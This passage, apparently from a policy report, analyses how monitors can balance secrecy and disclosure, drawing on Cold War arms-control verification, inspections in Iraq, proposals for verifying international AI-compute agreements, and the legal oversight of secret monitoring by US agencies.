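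The Carter administration faced the same questions while negotiating a second treaty, SALT II. Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, wanted to reassure Americans who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". In September 1978, President Carter agreed to acknowledge publicly that the United States used photographic satellites. American diplomats told the Soviets and allied governments before he announced it on 1 October in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center.

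Almost everything else stayed secret. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), a staff memo written three days before the speech, reminded employees that they still could not admit that their agency existed. The government waited until 1987 to acknowledge that its satellites could send back images almost immediately, and until 1996 to acknowledge that other satellites intercepted signals.

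The feared backlash did not come. Members of Congress treated the announcement as something of a non-event, according to a State Department summary attached to CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978). A Soviet diplomat called such satellites the "backbone" of both sides' verification, though he warned that other countries might be sensitive about them. But the announcement did less good than its supporters had hoped. Members of the public remained sceptical that the United States could verify SALT II, and the State Department thought it might have to say more about the satellites to persuade them. Disclosing that a monitoring method exists does little to reassure people who doubt that it can detect cheating.

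Carter's speech would have been more convincing with details, but disclosing them would also have been more dangerous. In the same year, prosecutors charged William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, with selling Soviet intelligence the manual for the KH-11, a photographic satellite. The manual could help Soviet planners work out what the satellite would miss, whereas they could learn almost nothing from the speech.

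### Encrypted missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios data about its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American listening stations and satellites picked up these signals from Soviet tests, and analysts used them to estimate the missiles' size and accuracy. The Soviets could prevent this by encrypting the data, which was far easier than hiding a missile silo.

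SALT II, signed in June 1979, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except when doing so "impedes verification of compliance", according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press account, reports that American negotiators conceded that deciding when encryption impeded verification would be a "judgment call". To prove a breach, the United States would have to explain which data it needed and could not get.

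Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, quotes a secret American report on the commission's meetings. When the Americans complained about encryption, a Soviet official asked them to specify which information they could not pick up. They refused because the answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment. The request may have been a trap, but it was also reasonable for a state accused of breaking such a vague rule.

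One American negotiator, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the clause a "Catch 22". He said the Soviets agreed not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty's limits, then kept out of the treaty the limits that would have made the data relevant. He opposed the final agreement, so he was not neutral, but the wording does have this weakness.

The clause never had a fair test, because the United States did not ratify SALT II. Soviet encryption reportedly rose sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, who had led the American negotiators, believed this was because Washington had made clear it would not ratify the treaty. But the problem had begun earlier, during the negotiations. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, another press account, describes an encrypted test of the largest Soviet missile in December 1978. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation,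 President Reagan cited encryption as one of his reasons for abandoning SALT II in 1986.

American officials faced the same choice when they negotiated the next major treaty, START. In November 1990, White House staff asked the National Reconnaissance Office what technical standards they should set for Soviet telemetry if they had to set any. The agency replied in *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990) that it preferred a general promise by both sides to exchange recordings and keep their signals "sufficient" for monitoring, as defined by their current practices. It also listed technical standards in case negotiators needed them, but the government has censored the list. Setting a minimum signal strength would have given Soviet engineers a good idea of how sensitive American receivers were.

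Exchanging data largely avoided this problem. Under the START rules, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, the side that tested a missile had 65 days to explain how it had encoded the telemetry. The monitoring side no longer had to reveal what it could intercept in order to show that something was missing. In return, it gave up some secrecy by handing over data from its own tests.

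### Inspections under the INF Treaty

Satellites could count missile silos, but they were much less reliable at counting the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, the agreement in the 9M729 dispute. These missiles were smaller, and their mobile launchers could move at night. Each side therefore needed inspectors to confirm that the other had destroyed its old missiles and was not making new ones.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. The Soviets refused, believing that inspectors would look for weaknesses in their other weapons. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see stealth technology, radar and factory processes. The CIA recommended no inspections.

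In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory. They also designed a sensor for its exit to detect whether a departing missile was banned, without revealing the technical details of legal missiles made there. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations elsewhere, but American officials judged that the system would detect enough. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

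Keeping the inspection method secret would have defeated its purpose, because Soviet officials had to know where inspectors could go and what the sensor would record before they could decide whether the method was safe. The two sides protected their military secrets by limiting what inspectors could see.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty became possible when both governments saw the trade-off as mild. New procedures explain much of the American change of mind. The Soviet change is less clear, because it also came from political leaders who decided that their generals had been citing security to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that leadership changes and other political upheavals can make arms control possible. The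 Soviet Union may therefore have accepted a good inspection design only because it had a new leader.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons. Having lost the war, Iraq had little say over the inspectors' powers, whereas the Soviet Union had negotiated every visit.

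Iraq hid much of its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. American officials therefore had reason to treat later obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But after the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute Iraq's later obstruction of inspectors mainly to Saddam's fear for his own safety. The organisation that concealed weapons also protected Saddam, and inspectors wanted to visit his palaces. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at sites connected with the regime's security.

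The spying he feared was real. On 6 January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on Saddam's security services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, but said UNSCOM had asked for the help. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information relevant to hidden weapons and kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard both its weapons and its leader.

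A second report, in March, was more damaging. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. *The Washington Post* reported that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this second operation, unlike the first, took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House refused to discuss whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM, but a spokesman insisted that all its activities had supported the inspections, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

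If the March report was right, the hidden antennas did not help verify Iraq's disarmament. They gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out and made every UNSCOM camera suspect. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and two successive heads of UNSCOM worried that such charges would make future arms agreements harder to verify.

The revelations did not drive the inspectors out of Iraq. Iraq had banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes. Springer says Iraq's refusal to cooperate ended the inspections in practice. France, Russia and China already wanted to lift sanctions, and Time reported in early 1999 that they also wanted to replace UNSCOM with monitors who would get on better with Iraq. The revelations probably made it much harder for UNSCOM to return, because they weakened its remaining defenders. Earlier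 suspicions of spying may also have contributed to Iraq's bans, but they are difficult to separate from Iraq's wish to end sanctions.

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended relying on UN employees where possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The panel wanted future monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the North Korean dispute, was chosen to lead UNMOVIC. He accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return.

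These changes reduced the opportunities for spying, but Iraq still had to trust that none of the inspectors secretly worked for a foreign government. UNMOVIC also could not ensure that the United States would recognise compliance. Its inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. This seems too confident, since the United States had wanted to remove Saddam for years and might have attacked even a disarmed Iraq.

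### Were satellites a special case?

The United States could acknowledge its satellites with little loss because the Soviets already knew about them and could not easily hide a missile field. The American experience is therefore limited evidence about methods that violators don't yet suspect or could quickly defeat. The early treaties also dealt mostly with weapons that satellites could count, so they succeeded partly because negotiators left out weapons that were harder to count.

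But satellites could be fooled. Allen noted in 1972 that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid satellite detection. They could have built a roof over a silo for much less than the cost of the missile inside it. SALT II therefore banned any shelter over a silo that impeded verification. Such a roof would itself have been a violation, and American analysts could see it even if they could not see under it.

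A ban on concealment works best when the monitor can see that the other side is hiding something. Listening stations could detect that a signal was encrypted even when they couldn't decode it, though SALT II's wording was vague enough to allow disputes over whether the encryption broke the rules. A mobile missile that moved at night might leave no sign, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

The ban also depended on both governments wanting the agreements to survive. Each had satellites to protect and could retaliate if the other interfered with them. Chip smugglers have not agreed to any such ban and do not face that kind of retaliation. BIS could still apply the same idea to licensed buyers by making it a breach of the licence to block a location check or move servers without telling the agency. It could then penalise a buyer for hiding the chips even if it never found them.

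## Monitoring proposals for AI agreements between states

An agreement to limit AI would be harder to monitor than the early missile treaties. Monitors can count silos from satellite images, but those images can't show whether the chips in a data centre are training a forbidden model or processing customers' queries. States have not yet signed any such agreement, so the evidence comes from proposals and modelling. Monitors would have to check the data centres that a state has declared and search for any that it has hidden. They could keep very little secret when checking declared sites, but a great deal when searching for hidden ones.

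### Checks on declared data centres

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It would require states to put every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities declared to an international technical body. Within 120 days, states would give the body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and they would update it every 90 days. They would need the body's approval to move any chips. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

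A state can't accept verification checks without knowing what they involve. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which differ in how much the inspected state would have to know about them.

| Layer | What the inspected state would have to know | What the monitor could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | What the features record and who can read it | The tests it runs on the records |
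| Devices that copy the data passing between chips | The full design, because both sides vet the devices | The tests it runs on the data |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar signals | Where the sensors are and what they measure | Which of the declared calculations it will repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | That staff can report violations safely | Who has reported |
| Interviews with staff | Whom the interviewers want to see | What the interviewers already know |
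| National intelligence | That rivals collect it | Almost everything else |

As with location checks, publishing the design of the first layer would not prove that a chip had no hidden functions. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in separate devices attached to the network. These can use chips made with older technology, which the two sides could manufacture together, and they might be ready after several months of focused work.

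The Oxford report also describes a way to check a calculation without showing it to the rival:

1. As the data centre works, approved hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code matches only that data but does not reveal it.
2. The inspected state gives the codes to the monitor.
3. The state later brings the data, including the model and its training code, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard.
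4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, so the state can't substitute something harmless.
5. The monitor's tests run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

Everything about this procedure can be public except the data and the tests. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep parts of their tests secret, so that developers and other states can't find ways round them. A monitor can replace a leaked test, like a cryptographic key, without rebuilding the system. But secret tests also pose a risk to the inspected state, because a program presented as a safety test could reveal trade secrets in its results. Harack and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test does what the monitor says and nothing else, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

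Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the hardware layers until research makes them much stronger, but that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on these three methods.

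### Searches for hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that the proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and five protect whistleblowers. They counted only two that include cyber or signals intelligence, but this count is too low because it omits the draft superintelligence treaty, whose definition of national technical means covers both. Still, two of the proposals include none of the eight search methods in the comparison.

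Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. This is a serious gap because, as they write, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show" if hidden sites stay hidden.

Intelligence agencies can't watch every calculation in a rival's data centres, and Harack and colleagues doubt that they ever could. But agencies can notice that a state has left a data centre off its register without knowing what calculations it runs. Secrecy is most useful for catching these omissions. Suppose a state has 100 clusters and plans to leave five off its register, and its rival has secretly located some of the 100. If the rival has an independent 20% chance of knowing about each of the five, the chance that it knows about at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the rival published its list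 before the state filed its register, the state could declare every site on the list and hide five others.

The rival should therefore announce that it has a list but keep the contents secret until the register arrives. The list matters less later. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

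The draft treaty leaves most of this searching to national agencies. It repeats the promises in the 1972 missile agreements not to interfere with verification or conceal activity from it. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would collect information from all members.

However, the treaty's rules for sharing intelligence conflict. One clause requires the technical body to protect confidential information, but another requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If Japan sent in a tip from an informant at a Chinese data centre, the second clause would require the body to pass it to China. Japan would presumably keep quiet, as Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts.

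Acting on a tip would be difficult too. A state that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But an Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could see the evidence against it and then veto an inspection of its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a stricter precedent. The convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, although no state has ever done so.

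Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, asks how states could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. Overhead imagery would miss much of this research because it can start with very few chips. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and groups most of them by whether they apply to covert projects or to organisations that have declared themselves. For declared organisations, the best options are automated reviews of code and of what the AI models are doing, which the organisations would have to know about and install. For covert projects, Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective.

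Whistleblowing works best when the programme is well publicised and keeps whistleblowers' identities secret. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the money it collects, protects their anonymity, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The parties to an AI agreement could advertise similar rewards. A government planning a covert project would then have to worry that any engineer it hired might report it, even if none ever did.

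### How much detection is enough to deter

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how often monitors would have to catch a cheat. In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause the development of more capable AI. Either could secretly resume work, but if the other found out in time, it would resume too and they would race. Gan gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units.

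| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| It secretly advances and the other country does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps to the pause while the other country advances | 0.6 |

The leader has 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating, because the follower would need that long to close its six-month lag. Most of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, so that progress slows as the gap closes.

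Discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one discovery in 12 months is 1 − e^(−12*m*), and the follower's expected payoff from cheating is

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−12*m*)

where 2.2 is the difference between getting away with it and being caught. Cheating is worth exactly 2.5, the same as cooperating, when *m* is about 0.0319. At that rate, monitors would make a discovery once every 31 months on average and would catch 32% of secret advances in time.

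This low rate of detection is enough to deter the follower because cheating would risk a loss of 1.5 for a gain of 0.7. But a follower reckless enough to cheat anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To bring that down to 10%, the two countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. In Gan's example they would pay for at most 0.056 a month, because any more monitoring would cost more than they gained by cooperating.

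The required rate also rises during the pause. Chips keep accumulating even if nobody trains new models on them, so a cheat who starts later can catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Gan finds that the two countries would stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start.

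These dates depend on illustrative payoffs, which Gan did not estimate. The model also assumes that a country that discovers cheating will respond. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, the leader would, during the first six months, rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

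Two other assumptions matter more for secrecy. Gan assumes that every finding is truthful and public, so the disclosure dilemma never arises. Gan also measures the cost of monitoring only in resources, which leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. A method that revealed targets to the rival's military would have the same cost in the model as one that used the same resources and revealed nothing of the kind.

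False alarms would weaken deterrence here too. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that monitors raise an alarm 38% of the time when the follower cheats and 10% of the time when it complies, and that every alarm starts a race. Cheating is then worth slightly more to the follower than complying (2.36 versus 2.35), even though the monitors catch more cheating than Gan's threshold requires.

### When a rival underestimates the monitor

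In Gan's model, the two countries agree on the amount of monitoring and share the burden, so both know how strong it is. The following illustration uses Gan's payoffs but removes this shared knowledge, and it is not one of Gan's results. Suppose the leader has a secret capability that raises its true rate to 0.04 discoveries a month, but the follower believes the rate is 0.02.

| | Discoveries per month | Chance of detection in 12 months | Value of cheating |
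|---|---|---|---|
| What the follower believes | 0.02 | 21% | 2.73 |
| The rate needed to deter | 0.0319 | 32% | 2.50 |
| The true rate | 0.04 | 38% | 2.36 |

The follower cheats because it believes cheating is worth 2.73, more than the 2.5 it would get by complying. Cheating is actually worth only 2.36, so the leader's monitoring would have deterred a follower that estimated this value correctly.

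The leader loses much more from this mistake than the follower does. It has a 38% chance of discovering the cheating and ending up in a race it wanted to avoid, with a payoff of 1.0, and a 62% chance of not discovering it in time, with a payoff of 0.6. Its expected payoff is about 0.75 before the cost of monitoring, compared with 2.5 if the follower had known the truth.

As with smugglers, disclosing the capability is worthwhile if enough of it would survive countermeasures. Here the leader could lose about 20% of it and still maintain deterrence, which requires a rate of only 0.0319.

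Vagueness can also weaken deterrence, even when the follower's guess is right on average. A follower might think the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.06. If it knew the rate was the average, 0.035, it would be deterred. But cheating is worth 2.95 at the lower rate and 2.07 at the higher one, for an average of 2.51, so the follower cheats. The high rate does not make up for the low one because each further increase in the rate adds less to the chance of catching a cheat at least once. A government that strongly disliked uncertainty might still comply, as many of the students in the laboratory experiments did.

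The leader could try to reveal its detection rate without revealing its method. For instance, two countries could agree that each may hide ten harmless clusters of chips. Each side would give a neutral body a list of the places it suspected, and the body would announce only how many of the other side's ten clusters were on it. A country that learned its rival had found four would have a rough idea of its chance of being caught. It would not know which four, so it would learn little about where to hide. The exercise would be a weaker guide to real violations, because a government would presumably hide a real project more carefully.

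### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States could also try to restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state that sees a rival close to AI dominance would probably sabotage the rival's project. The state might begin with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. They think fear of sabotage could deter every state from seeking dominance, and they call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

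For this kind of deterrence to work, a state has to find out that the rival's project exists and has become dangerous early enough to stop it. It also has to know where the chips are. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) points out that deterrence regimes "depend upon the ability to locate a rival's compute". The rival also has to believe that the state can do all this. Underestimating the leader's monitoring led to a race in the previous example, but here the same mistake could lead to an attack.

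The means of attack are much harder to reveal than the means of detection. A government that has broken into a rival's data centre can't prove it without helping the rival's engineers shut it out. The United States had this problem with CANOPY WING, its secret programme against Soviet command systems. A state could threaten sabotage in general terms, but a confident rival might not believe it. A threat to use missiles is more credible because everyone knows they exist, but it is also much more dangerous.

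Poor visibility also leads to mistaken attacks. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Spies correctly identify 80% of those and wrongly accuse 10% of the others, so they accuse 40 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. About 70% of their accusations are false. A state with a harmless project would have a strong reason to let inspectors see it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore favour more transparency between rivals, including inspections that use AI to protect confidential information.

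But the threat of sabotage also gives a government good reason to keep the locations of its data centres secret. The draft superintelligence treaty has a milder version of this problem. Its commentary recommends concentrating chips in a few declared facilities, partly because these are easier to "surveil and disable if necessary", and another article says that states may have to take drastic action to stop a dangerous project. The register that lets a state prove its compliance would also be a list of targets. A defence ministry might accept this if both sides were equally exposed, but it would be much less willing if its rival could strike faster or had hidden some chips.

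### Public monitoring by satellite

Private researchers already do some of this monitoring in the open. Epoch AI finds large data centres through public documents and earlier research, then uses building permits, company papers and satellite images to confirm the details. The Federation of American Scientists has done similar work on nuclear weapons for years. In July 2021 its researchers used commercial satellite images to find a field of about 110 missile silos under construction near Hami in western China.

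Like the commercial images of Iran's centrifuge workshop, these findings are public and expose no spy satellite. They also make official secrecy less valuable, because an agency gains little by hiding that it knows about a building already shown on a public website. But publicity did not stop China from building its new silo fields, which the US Defense Department judged were probably finished by the end of 2022. China had not promised not to build them, so other states had no commitment to enforce.

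The public record is also uneven, because data centres are easier to find in countries that publish building permits and where companies publicise their facilities to investors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an earlier estimate of the number of large data centres was probably too low, partly because it missed Chinese facilities. A public catalogue might therefore reveal more about the United States than about China, and American officials could see it as a one-sided disclosure.

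A government with a hidden site could check the catalogue to see whether outsiders had noticed it, but it would learn little if the site was missing, because the site might still be on a secret list in Washington. Public and secret monitoring therefore work well together, since the catalogue shows that detection is possible and the chance of a secret list makes it risky to rely on gaps in the catalogue.

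Independent researchers can publish at any time, but a government that is secretly monitoring the same site may want them to wait. An agency could ask them to delay, as agencies sometimes ask newspapers to do, but the request would confirm that the site was important. Researchers who agreed too often would also lose the independence that makes their findings persuasive.

### Publishing research on concealment

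In a study of underwater data centres published in September 2026, Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea and whether others could find it. They concluded that such a project would be possible in principle but unlikely, because only a wealthy state could manage it, and only with high costs and long delays. Other ways of hiding chips would be easier. Monitors would be much more likely to detect the project during construction or maintenance than while it was running.

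Monitors can use these conclusions to decide where to look and how much to spend, and treaty negotiators can use them to decide which search rights to ask for. Teague and colleagues note that some of the most useful searches would be so intrusive that an agreement would have to permit them explicitly. If negotiators learned this only after signing, the monitored state would have no reason to agree to the searches. They could ask during negotiations, when a refusal would itself be suspicious.

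But the study also discusses the conditions in which each detection method works badly, which a violator could use to avoid detection. Scher acknowledges that verification research "could serve as a guide for evaders", but judges this risk too small to outweigh the benefits. Researchers are not neutral judges of whether to publish their own work, but the argument for publishing is fairly strong in this case. Any state that could build a huge data centre under the sea has naval engineers who could work out how to hide it, whereas many of the governments that would vote on a treaty have no such experts.

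The argument is weaker for methods that a small group could use. A smuggler with no engineers might learn a great deal from a paper that contained nothing new to a navy. The effect of publication also depends on whether monitors can do anabout the weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a state will try some method of concealment and a 20% chance that monitors would catch it, so the chance of a successful violation is 4%. Publication makes the method better known and raises the chance of an attempt to 8%. If monitors respond by improving their chance of detection to 70%, the chance of a successful violation falls to 2.4%. If they improve detection only to 40%, the chance of a successful violation rises to 4.8%.

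Researchers can publish only part of their work on monitoring. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved technical problems with monitoring hardware so that engineers can work on them. They omit the equivalent problems with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, partly because their research is unclassified. This division is sensible because many engineers could help to fix a weak sensor, but few people outside an intelligence agency could fix a weakness in how it recruits informants.

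Researchers who study concealment could likewise publish how difficult a method is, what it would cost and which inspection rights a treaty would need. They could send the exact conditions in which detection fails to the agencies that would search. But those agencies belong to particular governments, so a British researcher who briefed only British and American officials would help one side of a future agreement. Chinese officials might later wonder what else their counterparts knew.

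## Oversight of monitoring the public cannot see

An agency that hides how it monitors people also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the monitoring works or is lawful. BIS could mistake an honest distributor for a smuggler, open servers without legal authority, or inspect one company more often than its rivals because the company had angered the White House. The people harmed might never find out. BIS could also keep paying for trackers that smugglers routinely remove.

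One US National Security Agency (NSA) programme had several of these problems. From 2006, with the approval of a secret court, the NSA collected bulk records of who had called whom in the US and when. Under the court's rules, the NSA could check these records only against numbers it had good reason to link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard.

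The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog whose members can see classified files, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. Secret oversight had caught the misuse of the list, but nobody outside the government could challenge the programme's legality in court until the leak.

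### Secret rules and secret techniques

The NSA's technique was to collect everyone's phone records and search them later. The government also kept secret a rule it had persuaded the court to accept, under which a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation covered practically all phone records. Unlike a technique, which is how an agency finds violations, a rule determines what people must do and what officials may do to them.

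In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who judges his subjects by a secret code, and argued that this king has not made law at all. People can't obey a rule they don't know, and someone accused of breaking it can't show that an official has misread it. Officials can also bend a secret rule for a friend without anyone noticing. The argument doesn't apply to most monitoring techniques, because a driver can obey the speed limit without knowing where the radar is.

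Publishing a rule can sometimes reveal the monitoring method. If the government had published its interpretation of "relevant", anyone could have guessed that it was collecting phone records in bulk. Publishing the threshold for testing AI models can also help developers avoid the test.

Banking law offers one alternative to secrecy. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers used to split large deposits to stay below that figure. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, and left the threshold public. An AI regulator could likewise publish its threshold and penalise developers who hid a model's abilities to stay under it, but not those who actually built a weaker model.

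### What US law lets agencies withhold

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge can read the documents in private. The Supreme Court said in 1975 that the act reflects a strong aversion to "secret (agency) law", so an agency can't withhold the rules it applies by calling them internal advice.

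Exemption 7(E) covers records compiled for law enforcement that would reveal techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also covers guidelines for investigators if releasing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". Appeals courts disagree about whether an agency must show this risk for techniques as well, but the courts that require it ask for little proof. The main limit is that the exemption generally does not protect techniques the public already knows. In 1995 an appeals court ordered the FBI to release records about "pretext" phone calls, in which an agent pretends to be someone else, because the technique was common knowledge. A court might therefore let BIS withhold the design and hiding places of trackers in shipments, but not the fact that agents put them there.

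**Export-control information.** A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold information it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements and enforcement, unless the secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Unlike under exemption 7(E), the department doesn't have to show that disclosure would help anyone break the law. The section covers licence decisions and the department's answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to them. Two exporters could therefore get different answers to the same question without knowing it, although the department can publish its answers with the names removed. The department can't use the section to withhold information from Congress or its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand the information, but members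 can't publish confidential material unless the full committee decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

**Tax audits.** The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can keep secret the standards it uses to choose tax returns for audit, and the data behind them, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after Philip and Susan Long had sued for the data. The tax code itself is public, and the IRS publishes how many returns it audits at each income level. Taxpayers can therefore know the rules and their rough odds of being audited, but not what would cause their return to be selected.

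Secrecy about how audits are selected can hide unfair treatment, even from the IRS itself. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. They traced much of the gap to how the IRS chose whom to audit among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own early findings supported the result. The researchers could do this because the government had given them access to confidential tax records, and they published the disparity without publishing the selection formula.

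### The 2003 case for war in Iraq

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. His main source was an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had defected to Germany. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, and American agencies relied on second-hand reports of what he said. Some CIA officials suspected he was making it up, but their doubts never reached Powell. After the invasion, investigators found no such factories, and in 2011 Curveball admitted he had lied.

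Outsiders quickly exposed a different error once they could see the evidence. The United States had obtained documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It gave copies to the IAEA in February 2003, and on 7 March the agency's head told the Security Council that they were not authentic. A State Department analyst had already suspected this in October 2002, but President Bush still said in January 2003, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

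In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the key judgments in the main American assessment of Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The same month a British inquiry under Lord Butler found that the British government had relied on its intelligence more heavily than was justified. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, but it was not authorized to investigate how politicians had used the intelligence.

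Secrecy also misled people inside the government. The Senate committee criticised the CIA for keeping information about its human sources from analysts who needed it to judge their reliability. The public was even less well informed. The classified assessment had presented many of its claims as judgments and named the agencies that disagreed, but the version published in October 2002 dropped much of the cautious wording and left out those agencies' names. The government could have published those doubts without exposing any informants.

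Members of Congress could read the classified assessment before they voted to authorise the war that month. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary. Access to the evidence did little good when so few members used it, though many might have voted the same way after reading it.

### The undisclosed framework for testing AI models

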